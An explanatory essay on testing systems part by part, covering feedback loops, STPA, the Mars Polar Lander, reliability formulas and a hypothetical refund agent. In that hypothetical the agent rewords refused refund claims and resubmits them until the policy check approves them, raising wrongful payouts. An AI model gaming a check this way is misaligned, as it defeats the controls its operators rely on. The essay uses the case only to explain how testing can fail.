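# Testing systems with feedback loops by testing their parts

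## What testing by parts assumes

Testing by parts means testing each part of a system separately and inferring from the results how the whole system will behave. Engineers use it for aircraft, electronics and ordinary software, and have extended it to AI systems. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), which teaches a method of finding hazards called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a system as a set of things that act together as a whole to achieve a common goal. A part is a piece of a system that someone can run and test by itself. Signals, data or forces pass between a part and the rest of the system through an agreed route called an interface.

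In a payroll calculation, one part adds up an employee's hours, another multiplies them by the hourly rate, and a third subtracts tax. Each part passes a number to the next, and the interface consists of that number and an understanding of what it means (euros or cents, with or without overtime). An accountant can test the tax part alone by entering a gross salary of 3,000 euros and comparing the result with the right answer from the tax table. The tax part's output does not affect its input.

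A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches a heater on or off, the heater warms the room, and the room's new temperature is the thermostat's next reading. This is a feedback loop, a path by which a part's output later changes that part's own input, whether directly or through other parts, memory, people or the environment. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a standard control textbook, calls a system closed-loop when its parts form a cycle and open-loop when something breaks the cycle. Designers usually create the cycle on purpose. Feedback lets the heater hold the room at 20 degrees when a window is open, without needing a sensor on the window. According to the same page, feedback can also make a system unstable, and it makes the parts' behavior over time depend on one another.

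Tests can also be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test of the thermostat, the tester feeds it a recorded series of temperatures and checks each command it sends. In a closed-loop test, the tester connects it to a heater and a room, real or simulated, so that each command alters the next reading. If the radiator stays hot for a while after the heater switches off, the room may climb past its target. Only the closed-loop test can catch this, because the recorded temperatures don't respond to the thermostat's commands.

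Here, an agent is an AI system that acts in repeated steps and uses the results of earlier steps to choose later ones. A coding agent, for example, edits a file, runs the program's tests, reads the error messages and edits again. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into a language model, which does the reasoning, and a harness, the surrounding software that manages memory, tools and permissions. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent's execution as closed-loop when each decision depends on the updated history of the agent's actions and their results. An agent is therefore more like the thermostat than the payroll, although it can write almost anything instead of choosing between two commands.

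### Why engineers test parts at all

Testing each part separately makes faults easier to find. When a payslip is wrong, a test of the whole payroll shows little more than the wrong amount, while a test of each part shows that the tax calculation used last year's rates. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, describes the same problem in a chain of agents. If someone changes an early agent's instructions and makes it worse, no agent reports an error, but the later agents work from poorer material. Unless the team keeps testing every agent separately, it sees only a drop in final quality.

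Manufacturers also want to use the same part in many systems. Leveson and Thomas describe modern aircraft electronics as a set of functions that different manufacturers may supply and update one at a time. If a supplier's own tests provided no evidence about a function once it was installed, every update would require retesting the whole aircraft from the start.

Testing whole systems is also slow and expensive. A full run of an agent can take several minutes and use a noticeable amount of paid model time, according to *The Agent Test Pyramid* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co. The pyramid is an old rule of thumb in software that about 70% of tests should cover single units, 20% a few units together, and 10% the whole system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar pyramid for agents, with many fast tests at the bottom and slower tests that give more confidence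 at the top. Systems of several agents need even more testing, because each added agent multiplies the number of combinations to try, and rare failures take many runs to show up.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains that each level of assembly inherits assurance from the level below, so testers of the whole need to examine only what the assembly adds. According to the paper, this saving relies on two assumptions: a part's behavior in its own test remains a reliable guide to its behavior once installed, and the behavior of the whole follows from the parts and their specified interactions.

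Agent developers mostly test parts. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional software tests in 137 of them. About half had some form of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial test, and the reviewers judged tests of multi-step tool use much less systematic than conventional tests. Part tests can also be incomplete. Xiong and colleagues studied the harness code that depends on the model's output in ten widely used agents. On average, the developers' tests executed 44% of its lines and caught 34% of the small faults that the researchers planted in it. Line coverage ranged from 5% in one project to 93% in another. So when an agent fails in use, the cause may be an interaction that no part test could reveal, or a part that nobody tested properly.

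### The claim in two halves

The claim examined here is that testing the parts is enough for a deterministic system without feedback, provided someone combines the results correctly, but that this method breaks down for agents and any other system whose outputs return as inputs.

Either half can be false while the other is true. If a system with no loop fails even though every part passes a sensible test, that would be evidence against sufficiency. If engineers use measurements of the parts to correctly predict how a system with a loop behaves, that would be evidence against breakdown.

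Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue something close to both halves of the claim in *Beyond Component Testing*, a survey of 262 papers. They write that classical testing assumes behavior is stable and decomposable enough for testers to judge the deployed system credibly from separate tests. In their view, that assumption remains valuable for deterministic subsystems but is no longer sufficient when the behavior of interest is an open-ended series of actions. Their version of both halves is milder. They point out that classical practice never treated the step from parts to whole as automatic, and always added tests of parts working together. They also still see a use for part tests inside agents, for example on tools and on the interfaces between programs.

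"Breaks down" is also vague. It could mean that part tests reveal nothing about a system with a loop, or only that they leave something out. Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray, in a textbook passage that EncycloReader reproduces, say that simple causal reasoning about a feedback system is difficult because each half influences the other, and that "it is necessary to analyze the system as a whole". An engineer may be able to do this without running the whole system, by measuring the parts and then calculating what happens when they form a loop. Much of the second half depends on whether that counts as testing by parts.

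### Determinism and feedback are separate properties

A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) leaves out internal state, defining deterministic software as software that gives the same output for the same input. The definition needs internal state because a system can give different outputs for the same input without being random. Many thermostats, for example, switch the heater on at 19 degrees, switch it off at 21, and leave it as it was in between. At 20 degrees, the heater may be on or off, depending on what happened before.

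The same paper contrasts deterministic traditional software with agents, which it describes as non-deterministic and as acting on an environment that feeds back to them. Both descriptions fit agents, so the two properties are easy to take for one. Mirto and colleagues keep them apart, with one entry for tests that give different results on repetition and another for failures that arise between parts. All four combinations exist:

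| | No feedback loop | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | A payroll calculation | A thermostat program controlling a simulated room |
| **Not deterministic** | A language model that sorts each incoming letter once, with some randomness in its answers | A coding agent that edits, runs the tests and edits again |

A single result from the letter sorter proves little, but the tester can submit the same letter a hundred times and count the results. (Setting the randomness to zero may not help. Richard and colleagues cite findings that repeated runs of language models can vary substantially even under settings that users expect to be deterministic.) The simulated thermostat gives identical results every time it runs from the same start, but it is hard to choose inputs for testing the thermostat alone, because the temperatures it receives depend on the commands it sends. The coding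 agent has both problems, and they compound because an early random difference changes what the agent sees next, and therefore everything after it.

A component can be deterministic and pass every repeatable test, yet still be part of a feedback loop. The AI Alliance's *Component Design* advises developers to isolate the model and test the remaining components by traditional, deterministic methods. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) likewise finds that unit tests work for an agent's tools, memory and knowledge bases. This is sound advice for testing those parts, but even a deterministic memory is one of the routes by which an agent's earlier output comes back as input.

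### Four conditions for analysis by parts

Leveson and Thomas, whose concern is accidents, write that people have for centuries handled complexity by breaking a system into pieces, examining each piece in isolation and combining the results. This works when the separation does not distort the property of interest, a requirement they state as four conditions. The examples below are from their handbook, except for the thermostat and the electrical circuit.

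- Each part operates independently. An aircraft had a system for clearing smoke after a battery malfunction, and the system worked by moving valves. The same malfunction shut down the unit that powered the valves, so the protection disappeared at the moment it was needed.
- Parts act the same alone as in the whole. A flight simulator at the University of Graz uses the same rudder pedals as the certified aircraft, and in the simulator the pedals often break. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator software left this out, so pilots, feeling no dip, kept braking longer and harder than necessary.
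- Parts are not subject to feedback loops or other indirect interactions. The thermostat and its room violate this through a loop. Rental cars on a ferry in Washington State violated it without any obvious loop: an anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, the ferry moved, and nobody could drive the cars ashore.
- It is possible to examine interactions in pairs and then combine them. Three appliances that draw 7 amps each, on a 16-amp circuit, break this condition. Any two run happily together and all three trip the breaker.

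The four conditions do not include determinism. The reliability calculations that Leveson and Thomas criticize even require a sort of randomness, because an analyst can only assign a probability to a failure that follows some statistical pattern. They object that software and human operators do not fit such a pattern. Only half of one condition concerns feedback, so a system with no feedback loops could still fail to meet the other three.

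A condition can also be broken even when the interface looks complete. The handbook retells a case from Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which one aircraft function sends others a yes-or-no signal, "flaps extended". The signal might mean that the flaps have left their retracted position, which becomes true almost at once, or that they have reached their first extended position, which can take 5 to 10 seconds. It might also refer only to the pilot's lever. If the sending team changes the meaning, the interface document stays the same, and the teams that use the signal may never learn of the change.

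Leveson and Thomas accept that the assumptions held, or nearly held, for the electromechanical systems that engineers used to build, and that they still hold for certain properties of modern software-heavy systems. Their plainest example is weight. An airliner weighs the sum of its parts even though it is full of feedback loops. They add in a footnote that even in electromechanical systems, subtle indirect interactions can spoil the combined result. In the lecture slides *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson says more bluntly that for tightly coupled, automated systems the assumptions "are no longer true". The slides argue for adopting STPA. The handbook is more careful, because it makes whether the assumptions hold depend on the property as well as the system.

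### Reliability and safety

People often confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a thing performs its intended function for a stated time under stated conditions. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable.

Leveson gives the example of someone firing a gun, pointed away from themselves, first in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable both times, but only the shot in the desert is safe. She concludes that safety, unlike reliability, depends on context. This slightly overstates the difference, since a reliability figure also holds only for stated conditions, and a gun that always fires in dry air may jam in mud. Her main point still holds, because no improvement to the gun's firing mechanism would make the shot in the mall any safer. She adds that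 increasing either safety or reliability can reduce the other. A gas heater that cuts out at the slightest doubt about its flame heats the house unreliably. Disabling the cut-out makes the heating more dependable but also more dangerous.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson and Thomas describe, shows how testing a part alone can miss a problem in how parts interact. Sensors on the landing legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the ground. Engineers testing the software against its requirements would have had no reason to include the false signal.

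Part tests usually check a part against its own requirements, so they are mainly evidence about reliability. How much they show about safety depends on whether someone has worked out which requirements the parts must meet to keep the whole system safe. Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which the system must enforce constraints on its own behavior. One of her examples is the minimum distance between two aircraft, which nobody can measure by testing only one of them.

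## Finding the feedback loops in a system

Before combining the results of part tests, an engineer has to know which parts can affect themselves through something else. A list of parts does not show this. Design diagrams often don't either, because designers tend to draw the route that a normal request takes from start to finish. A shop whose refund system has a loop might still draw it as three steps in a line: read the claim, check it against the refund policy, and pay.

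### Drawing what affects what

Engineers can look for loops by drawing the system as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows.

1. Choose the period that the drawing covers, such as one claim or one year.
2. List everything that can change the system's behavior in that period. This includes the parts, the people who use or supervise them, every store of data, and any piece of the environment that matters, like the room in the thermostat example.
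3. Draw an arrow from one item to another if a change in the first could alter what the second does later. The arrow need not carry data. Heat, delay and a loss of electrical power count as well.
4. Write on each arrow what passes along it.
5. Start at each item in turn, follow the arrows forward, and note every route that leads back to the start.

Ten items have 90 possible arrows between them, few enough to consider one by one. It is safer to include a doubtful arrow, which may lead to some extra testing, than to risk hiding a loop by leaving it out.

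For a single claim, the refund system looks like this:

```
claim → claim reader → policy check → payment service → ledger
                            ↑
                      order records
```

The claim reader is a language model that picks out the order number, the amount and the reason. The policy check is an ordinary program that looks up the order and applies the shop's rules. The ledger records what the shop has paid. No route leads from any of these items back to itself. A drawing covering a whole year would need to include the customers, because people who get their money back easily may claim more often.

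### Loops that diagrams leave out

Some loops are easy to miss because they involve something that designers don't think of as a connection:

- A program that gets no reply in time may send its request again. The diagram shows an arrow from the program to the server, but the reply, or its absence, is an arrow in the other direction. Under heavy load, retries can delay replies further and so cause more retries.
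- Two programs that never exchange data may share a disk or a daily allowance of model calls. If each can slow the other down, they form a loop through the shared resource, which therefore needs its own place in the drawing.
- A part that writes a note and reads it a week later changes its own input. The loop disappears from view if someone draws the memory inside the part's box.
- Customers notice which explanations win refunds and tell each other, so yesterday's decisions affect today's claims.
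- A company may train the next version of its claim reader on claims that the current version sorted, mistakes included. This loop closes once per version, so only a drawing that covers months will show it.

The flight simulator in Graz had a feedback loop through its users. A pilot presses the brakes, the software shows the aircraft's motion, and the pilot responds to what it shows. The software left out the dip of the nose, so pilots braked too hard and broke the pedals. Leveson and Thomas recommend adding the missing movement to the software. They write that someone who looked only at the broken pedals might instead punish the pilot, train pilots to handle the simulator differently, or improve the pedals. A diagram of the simulator has the same arrows as a diagram of a real aircraft, but the arrow back to the pilot carries less information, so it helps to write down what each arrow carries.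 A real cockpit also contains a loop between pilot and aircraft, and its pedals don't break, so the case violates the condition that parts act the same alone as in the whole, not the condition about feedback.

The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because its software stored a false touchdown signal. The sensors produced the signal briefly when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 meters up. The software read the sensors a hundred times a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. It kept that record for about a minute. At 40 meters, it began to act on touchdown signals, read the old record, and shut down the engines. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, estimates that the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 meters per second instead of the planned 2.4. The report calls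 this only the probable cause because the lander sent no data during its descent.

In this loss, the system violated the condition that rules out feedback loops and other indirect interactions. The software triggered steps of the landing sequence, so the false signal probably resulted from its own command to unfold the legs. The condition that parts act the same alone as in the whole seems to have held, since the sensors had given the same false signal on the ground and the software followed its code.

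Engineers had several chances to notice the fault. A test of the legs in June 1997 showed the false signal, and two weeks later engineers reviewed the touchdown code without considering it. In June 1998 they unfolded the legs of the assembled lander with the touchdown code running, but someone had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in a drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the feet to check the sensors, but they did not unfold the legs again. An engineer discovered the fault while testing the next lander, after pressing a "touchdown" button too early, letting go, and seeing the engines shut down anyway. Adding one line of code to clear the old record fixed the problem.

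### Grouping the parts that share a loop

Loops often overlap. If A and B affect each other, and so do B and C, then A and C affect each other through B even if no arrow joins them, so all three belong in one group. In graph theory, the term for such a group is a strongly connected component, meaning the largest set of items in which every item can reach every other by following the arrows. An item on no loop forms a group of one. Below, "unit" means one of these groups.

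To find a unit by hand, you can pick an item, then make one list of everything it can reach and another of everything that can reach it. The unit is the item you picked plus every item that appears on both lists. Repeating this with items that have no unit yet finds the remaining units. For large systems, you can use Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm, which finds all the units in time proportional to the number of items plus the number of arrows.

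If we shrink each unit to a single point and keep only the arrows between units, the resulting graph cannot contain a loop. If a route led from unit U to unit V and back, every item in U could reach every item in V and return, so U and V would have been one unit.

Because this graph has no loops, an engineer can order the units so that every arrow leads from an earlier unit to a later one, and testers can work in that order. The first unit gets its inputs only from outside the system, so testers can find out what those inputs will be. By testing the unit with those inputs, they learn what it passes on and therefore what inputs to use for the next unit. No unit's output can change that unit's later inputs.

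A whole unit is the smallest thing whose test results engineers can combine as if there were no loop. Every item in a unit can reach every other, so if a group of items leaves out even one, a route leads from the group to the omitted item and another leads back. In use, the group's output can therefore change its own input, and a tester who fixes the group's inputs in advance ignores this effect.

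This rule covers only feedback. Two units may still fail to work together because their teams disagree about what a signal such as "flaps extended" means. For some loops, engineers can calculate how the unit will behave from measurements of its parts, as long as they account for the loop.

A drawing that shows each moment separately has no loops, because later moments can't affect earlier ones. An agent's first step, for example, can affect its second, but not the reverse. The same part, however, appears in the drawing once for every step. To test the part's tenth appearance, a tester needs inputs that the first nine helped to produce, and gets them by running the loop.

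### The refund system as an agent

Suppose the shop replaces the claim reader with an agent. The agent can write to the customer and read the replies, reword a refused claim and resubmit it to the policy check, and repeat a payment order if it gets no confirmation. It also keeps notes on customers for later claims. The policy check and the payment service stay the same.

```
order records   → policy check
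customer        ⇄ agent
policy check    ⇄ agent
payment service ⇄ agent
memory          ⇄ agent
payment service → ledger
```

The customer, agent, policy check, payment service and memory now form a single unit. The order records stay outside it because nothing in this design writes to them, and the ledger stays outside because nothing reads it back. With the unit shrunk to one point, the system is a simple chain:

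```
order records → [customer, agent, policy check, payment service, memory] → ledger
```

The policy check hasn't changed, but its old test results now predict its performance less well. Suppose it wrongly approves 1 in 100 descriptions of bad claims, so 1% of bad claims get through in the original system. If the agent can submit each claim up to ten times in different words, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of approval, the share rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. It could be higher still if the agent uses the reason for each refusal to word its next attempt. A proof that the policy check is right for every possible input would still hold, but a pass rate measured on typical inputs no longer applies, because the agent changes which inputs are typical.

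The memory connects one claim to the next, so if the agent wrongly notes that a customer is reliable, the note can affect all of that customer's later claims. The shop could erase the notes after every claim, which would let testers start each test from the same state. The other four items would still form a unit, because the agent would exchange messages with each of them.

If a drawing covers a long period, nearly everything can end up in one unit, especially if the drawing includes retraining. In that case, a team can choose a shorter period and treat the model as fixed, as long as the team tests again after each retraining.

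### How STPA examines a loop

Once testers know that five items form a unit, they can use STPA, the method that Leveson and Thomas teach, to find what might go wrong inside it. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the system's control loops, look for commands that could be unsafe, and work out what might cause each one.

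The drawing is called a control structure. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person or a program, gives commands called control actions to a controlled process. Feedback from the process updates the controller's process model, which is its representation of the process's state. The controller uses this model to choose its next command. Command arrows point down the page and feedback arrows point up, which makes some mistakes easy to see, such as a controller that gives commands but receives no feedback about their effects.

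A process model can be wrong even though no part has failed. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in a crosswind in Moscow, touching down so gently that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots assumed they would and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up instead and hit a highway embankment. The automatic system's process model did not show that the aircraft had landed, and the pilots' model was wrong about the reversers.

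Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a control action can be unsafe. The brake examples below come from their handbook, and the refund examples apply the same four categories to the agent's payments.

| Unsafe control action | Automatic aircraft brakes | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving a command | Does not brake after landing, although the pilots armed the system | Never pays a valid claim |
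| Giving a command | Brakes during a normal takeoff | Pays a claim that the policy excludes |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Starts braking too long after touchdown | Pays before the policy check has answered |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Keeps paying monthly installments after refunding the full amount |

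They describe these four categories as provably complete, and put commands with the wrong size or direction in the second row. Analysts must also state the context, because a braking command that is necessary after landing is dangerous during takeoff.

The last step is to look for causes. Suppose the payment service pays a customer's refund but the confirmation gets lost. The agent's process model still shows the refund as unpaid, so the agent pays it again. Testers can test this scenario by running the agent and payment service together, blocking the confirmation, and counting the payments.

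Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure usually leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how a fire might spread. A team that drew only the control structure could miss a loop in which parts affect each other through heat, so it also needs the drawing of what affects what.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Older methods focus on failures. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with each part, lists the ways it can fail, and works forward to the consequences. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. For details, they refer readers to workshops on STPA at MIT, Leveson's own university.

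Other researchers have found a smaller advantage, or none. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students in three groups analyze train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used each method once. STPA produced 44% of the software safety requirements identified, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA was also the slowest, at an average of 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, which goes against the handbook's claim about cost. The three percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of a combined total and can't show whether STPA found everything that the other methods did. The experiment also produced only three group reports for each method, all by students with little experience of safety analysis.

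In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond, and concluded that the two gave similar results. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 message to a mailing list on system safety, a writer who appears to be Peter Ladkin recalled that Daniel Jackson had used Alloy, a tool for checking models of software, to find things that STPA had missed in an example from Leveson's book. VTT, a Finnish research center, compared several methods for use in nuclear plants in 2014. It reported that STPA had found faults that traditional methods missed, but wanted more independent experience with it.

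*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the study that gives the strongest evidence for STPA in a real plant. Experts had examined a fertilizer plant with HAZOP, a method that looks for deviations from normal operation, such as "no flow" in a pipe. They recommended 436 actions but missed a problem with a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team that did not know about the fire then used STPA and found the problem with less than half the people and time. However, HAZOP had already missed something at this plant, so the study cannot show how often HAZOP finds problems that STPA misses. John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also seems to have co-written the study. Leveson says that few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, and that many of them used STPA teams with little experience.

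These results give a team good reason to use STPA on a system with loops, but they don't justify abandoning fault trees. A fault tree did identify the probable cause of the Mars Polar Lander's loss. According to JPL, a team of more than 50 experts drew it up before the landing and included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. The team accepted the description that Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, gave of how it had designed and tested the software, but the software did not work as described.

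## Combining test results when the parts form no loop

Once every loop sits inside a unit, the arrows between units all lead forward, and an engineer can try to predict the system's performance from each unit's test results. Here, a unit that testers run as one piece counts as a part. The results are often success rates, such as 90% of inputs handled correctly, and the engineer wants the success rate of the whole system.

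### Parts in series and redundant parts

Many systems work only if all their parts work. Reliability engineers say that such parts are in series. If part A works nine times in ten, and part B works nine times in ten whether or not A has worked, then both work in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Two more parts like these bring the figure down to 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so a system of four fairly good parts fails about one time in three. Parts are independent if the success or failure of some makes no difference to the chances of the others. For independent parts in series, the system's success rate R is the product of the parts' rates:

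```
R = R₁ × R₂ × ... × Rₙ
```

This is Lusser's law, which Robert Lusser derived while analyzing the German V-1 missile. According to MacTutor's *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten V-1s that Germany built in the Second World War exploded on the launching pad or came down too soon, despite careful work on the quality of their parts. A US Department of Defense handbook traces the V-1 team's model to a theory of Erich Pieruschka's. Course notes from Auburn University apply the rule to a car's four tires. If each tire has a 99.5% chance of lasting a 500-mile trip, the chance that all four last is 0.995⁴, or about 98%. The notes assume that the tires fail independently, which would not be true on a road covered in broken glass.

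Redundant parts are parts that can stand in for one another, so the system fails only if all of them fail. For independent parts, the failure rates multiply instead of the success rates. Two redundant parts that each work nine times in ten both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* gives the general rule:

```
R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)...(1 − Rₙ)
```

It also covers systems that need some minimum number of working parts. If a system needs two of its three parts, and each part works with probability 0.9, then all three work with probability 0.729 and exactly two work with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243, so the system works with probability 0.972.

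Engineers draw these arrangements as reliability block diagrams. The system works if at least one path from left to right passes only through working blocks.

```
In series:      ──[ A ]──[ B ]──

                 ┌──[ A ]──┐
Redundant:     ──┤         ├──
                 └──[ B ]──┘
```

A block diagram differs from the graph of what affects what. For example, it shows the four tires in series even though no tire sends anything to another. To evaluate a larger diagram, an engineer can replace each series or redundant group with a single block that has the group's success rate, and repeat until one block remains. Some diagrams don't reduce this way, for example when the same part appears in two routes. The engineer then has to consider separately the case where that part works and the case where it fails.

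### Failures that happen together

Parts in the same system share power, weather, programmers and difficult inputs, so their failures often coincide. For two parts, one extra number is enough to correct the calculation. Write 1 when a part works and 0 when it fails. The product of the two values is 1 only if both parts work, so the average of the product is the probability that both work. If the parts work with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the difference between this average and p₁p₂ is their covariance. The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives:

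```
P(both work) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use this formula for successive steps of an AI agent, but it applies to any two parts that either work or fail. Failures have the same correlation as successes, so the probability that both parts fail is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) plus the same added term. If both parts work 90% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the term is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045:

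| | Independent | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts in series both work | 0.81 | 0.855 |
| Two redundant parts both fail | 0.01 | 0.055 |

The series does slightly better than Lusser's law predicts, because parts that fail together spoil one occasion instead of several. The redundant pair fails five and a half times as often as predicted. An engineer who wrongly assumes that failures are independent is therefore a little too pessimistic about a series and may be far too optimistic about a redundant pair.

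Negative correlation has the opposite effect. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one coin toss decides whether each of two steps succeeds. If both succeed on heads, the pair succeeds half the time, although multiplying predicts a quarter. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the pair never succeeds. In both cases, testing each step alone would show a 50% success rate. The possible range is narrower when each part works 90% of the time. Two such parts in series both work between 80% and 90% of the time, whatever the correlation.

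For three or more parts, knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough to calculate how often all the parts work. Suppose A and B each work half the time, independently, and C works exactly when one of them works and the other fails. All three never work at once, because C fails whenever A and B both work. Yet any two of the three are uncorrelated, and multiplying their probabilities would give a one in eight chance that all three work.

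In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts. For example, an aircraft battery malfunction also cut power to the valves meant to clear the battery's smoke. Separate fault rates for the battery and the valves would not reveal this link, however accurate they were.

In redundant software, a common cause of failure is harder to see. Some designers have several teams write the same program separately and take a majority vote on the results, hoping that the teams will make different mistakes. Hamlet, Mason and Woit explain in *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components* that nobody can run enough tests to show that a single program is reliable enough for flight control, so manufacturers rely on redundancy to reach the required reliability. But in a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written versions fail together more often than they would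 if their failures were independent. Hamlet and colleagues call coincident failure the most important unsolved problem in high-reliability computing and say that testing a system for it is impractical.

Determinism makes this problem worse. If two identical copies of a deterministic program are in the same state and get the same input, either both fail or neither does. The second copy protects against a broken computer but not against a fault in the program.

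### A limit that does not need independence

It is possible to avoid the correlation altogether by changing what testers measure. Take the parts in an order that follows the arrows, and let λₖ be the probability that part k fails given that all the earlier parts have succeeded. As Lin and colleagues note, the probability that every part succeeds is then exactly

```
R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)...(1 − λₙ)
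```

however the parts depend on one another. This looks like Lusser's law, but each factor now describes a part's success on the occasions when everything before it went right.

A simple limit on the system's failure rate follows. If any part fails, one of them must be the first to fail. For part k to be the first, all the earlier parts must succeed and part k must then fail, and the probability of this cannot exceed λₖ. Adding up the possibilities gives:

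```
P(system fails) ≤ λ₁ + λ₂ + ... + λₙ
```

Suppose the shop's original refund system, without the agent, misreads 3% of claims, its policy check decides wrongly on 1% of correctly read claims, and its payment service mishandles 0.1% of correct decisions. The shop then gives a wrong result on at most 4.1% of claims. This limit holds whether or not the claims that are hard to read are also hard to judge.

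In the earlier pair with ρ = 0.5, the second part fails 5% of the time when the first succeeds, compared with 10% overall. The exact formula gives a success probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, as before. The limit on the failure rate is 0.10 + 0.05 = 15%, close to the true rate of 14.5%.

Testers measure λₖ by giving part k correct outputs from the earlier parts, so they don't need to decide what the policy check should do with a misread claim. If a later part sometimes repairs an earlier mistake, the system's failure rate is lower than the sum of the λₖ, and the limit still holds. The limit becomes useless when there are many parts or unreliable ones, since twenty parts that each fail 10% of the time give a limit of 200%.

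The limit depends on the assumptions that each failure rate was measured on the inputs the part will receive in the system and that the system can fail only if one of its parts fails. Both can be false in a deterministic system with no loop.

### How one part changes another part's inputs

A part's failure rate is an average over the inputs the tester chose. Its operational profile is the mix of inputs it receives in use, with their frequencies. Hamlet and colleagues point out that engineers can state a mechanical part's failure rate without knowing its exact use, as long as that use stays within a tolerance, but a program's failure rate depends critically on its use. For example, a program that mishandles every date in February will show no failures when tested on July's orders. If a program is deterministic and keeps no state, it either always fails on a given input or never does, so the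 profile is the only source of chance.

In a system, the earlier parts determine much of a later part's profile, so the developer of the later part can't know it in advance. Hamlet and colleagues therefore propose that developers divide a part's possible inputs into ranges, test the part on random inputs from each range, and list the failure rate for each range on a data sheet. A system's designer would then weight these rates by how often inputs from each range will occur.

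They give an example with two programs. Program A takes a whole number between −65,535 and 65,535, subtracts 13, drops any minus sign and takes the square root. It passes the result to program B. In use, 30% of A's inputs are negative, 10% are zero and 60% are positive, and A fails on 1%, 0% and 0.1% of these. Its success rate is therefore

```
0.3 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.999 = 0.996
```

To find B's profile, the designer runs A on a sample of inputs from each of A's ranges, counts how many results fall into each of B's ranges, and weights the counts by A's own profile:

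| Input to B | B's failure rate | Share of what A sends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 10% | 0% |
| 1 to 10 | 0% | 10.2% |
| 11 to 100 | 0% | 14.1% |
| More than 100 | 2% | 75.7% |

B fails on 2% of 75.7% of its inputs, which gives a success rate of 0.985. The two programs in sequence succeed with probability 0.996 × 0.985, or about 0.981. (Hamlet and colleagues print 0.896 for A and 0.883 for the sequence, because they enter A's failure rate at zero as 1 instead of 0.)

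If B's developer had drawn test inputs evenly from everything B accepts, half of them would have been zero or less, and B would have scored only 94%. B does much better in this system because A almost never sends it such numbers. Another program in A's place could send B almost nothing but such numbers. Hamlet and colleagues point out that a sequence can magnify the failures of its second part to any degree, since the first part may send mostly inputs on which the second fails.

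The method assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each range, but the example breaks this assumption. The largest result A can produce is about 256. B accepts more than 65,000 whole numbers above 100, and A sends it only about 156 of them. The 2% failure rate comes from tests across the whole range. If B fails on every number from 101 to 256, it will fail on three quarters of what A sends. If B's failures in this range all occur above 256, it will never fail on the numbers above 100 that A sends. The designer could ask for narrower ranges or test B on A's outputs.

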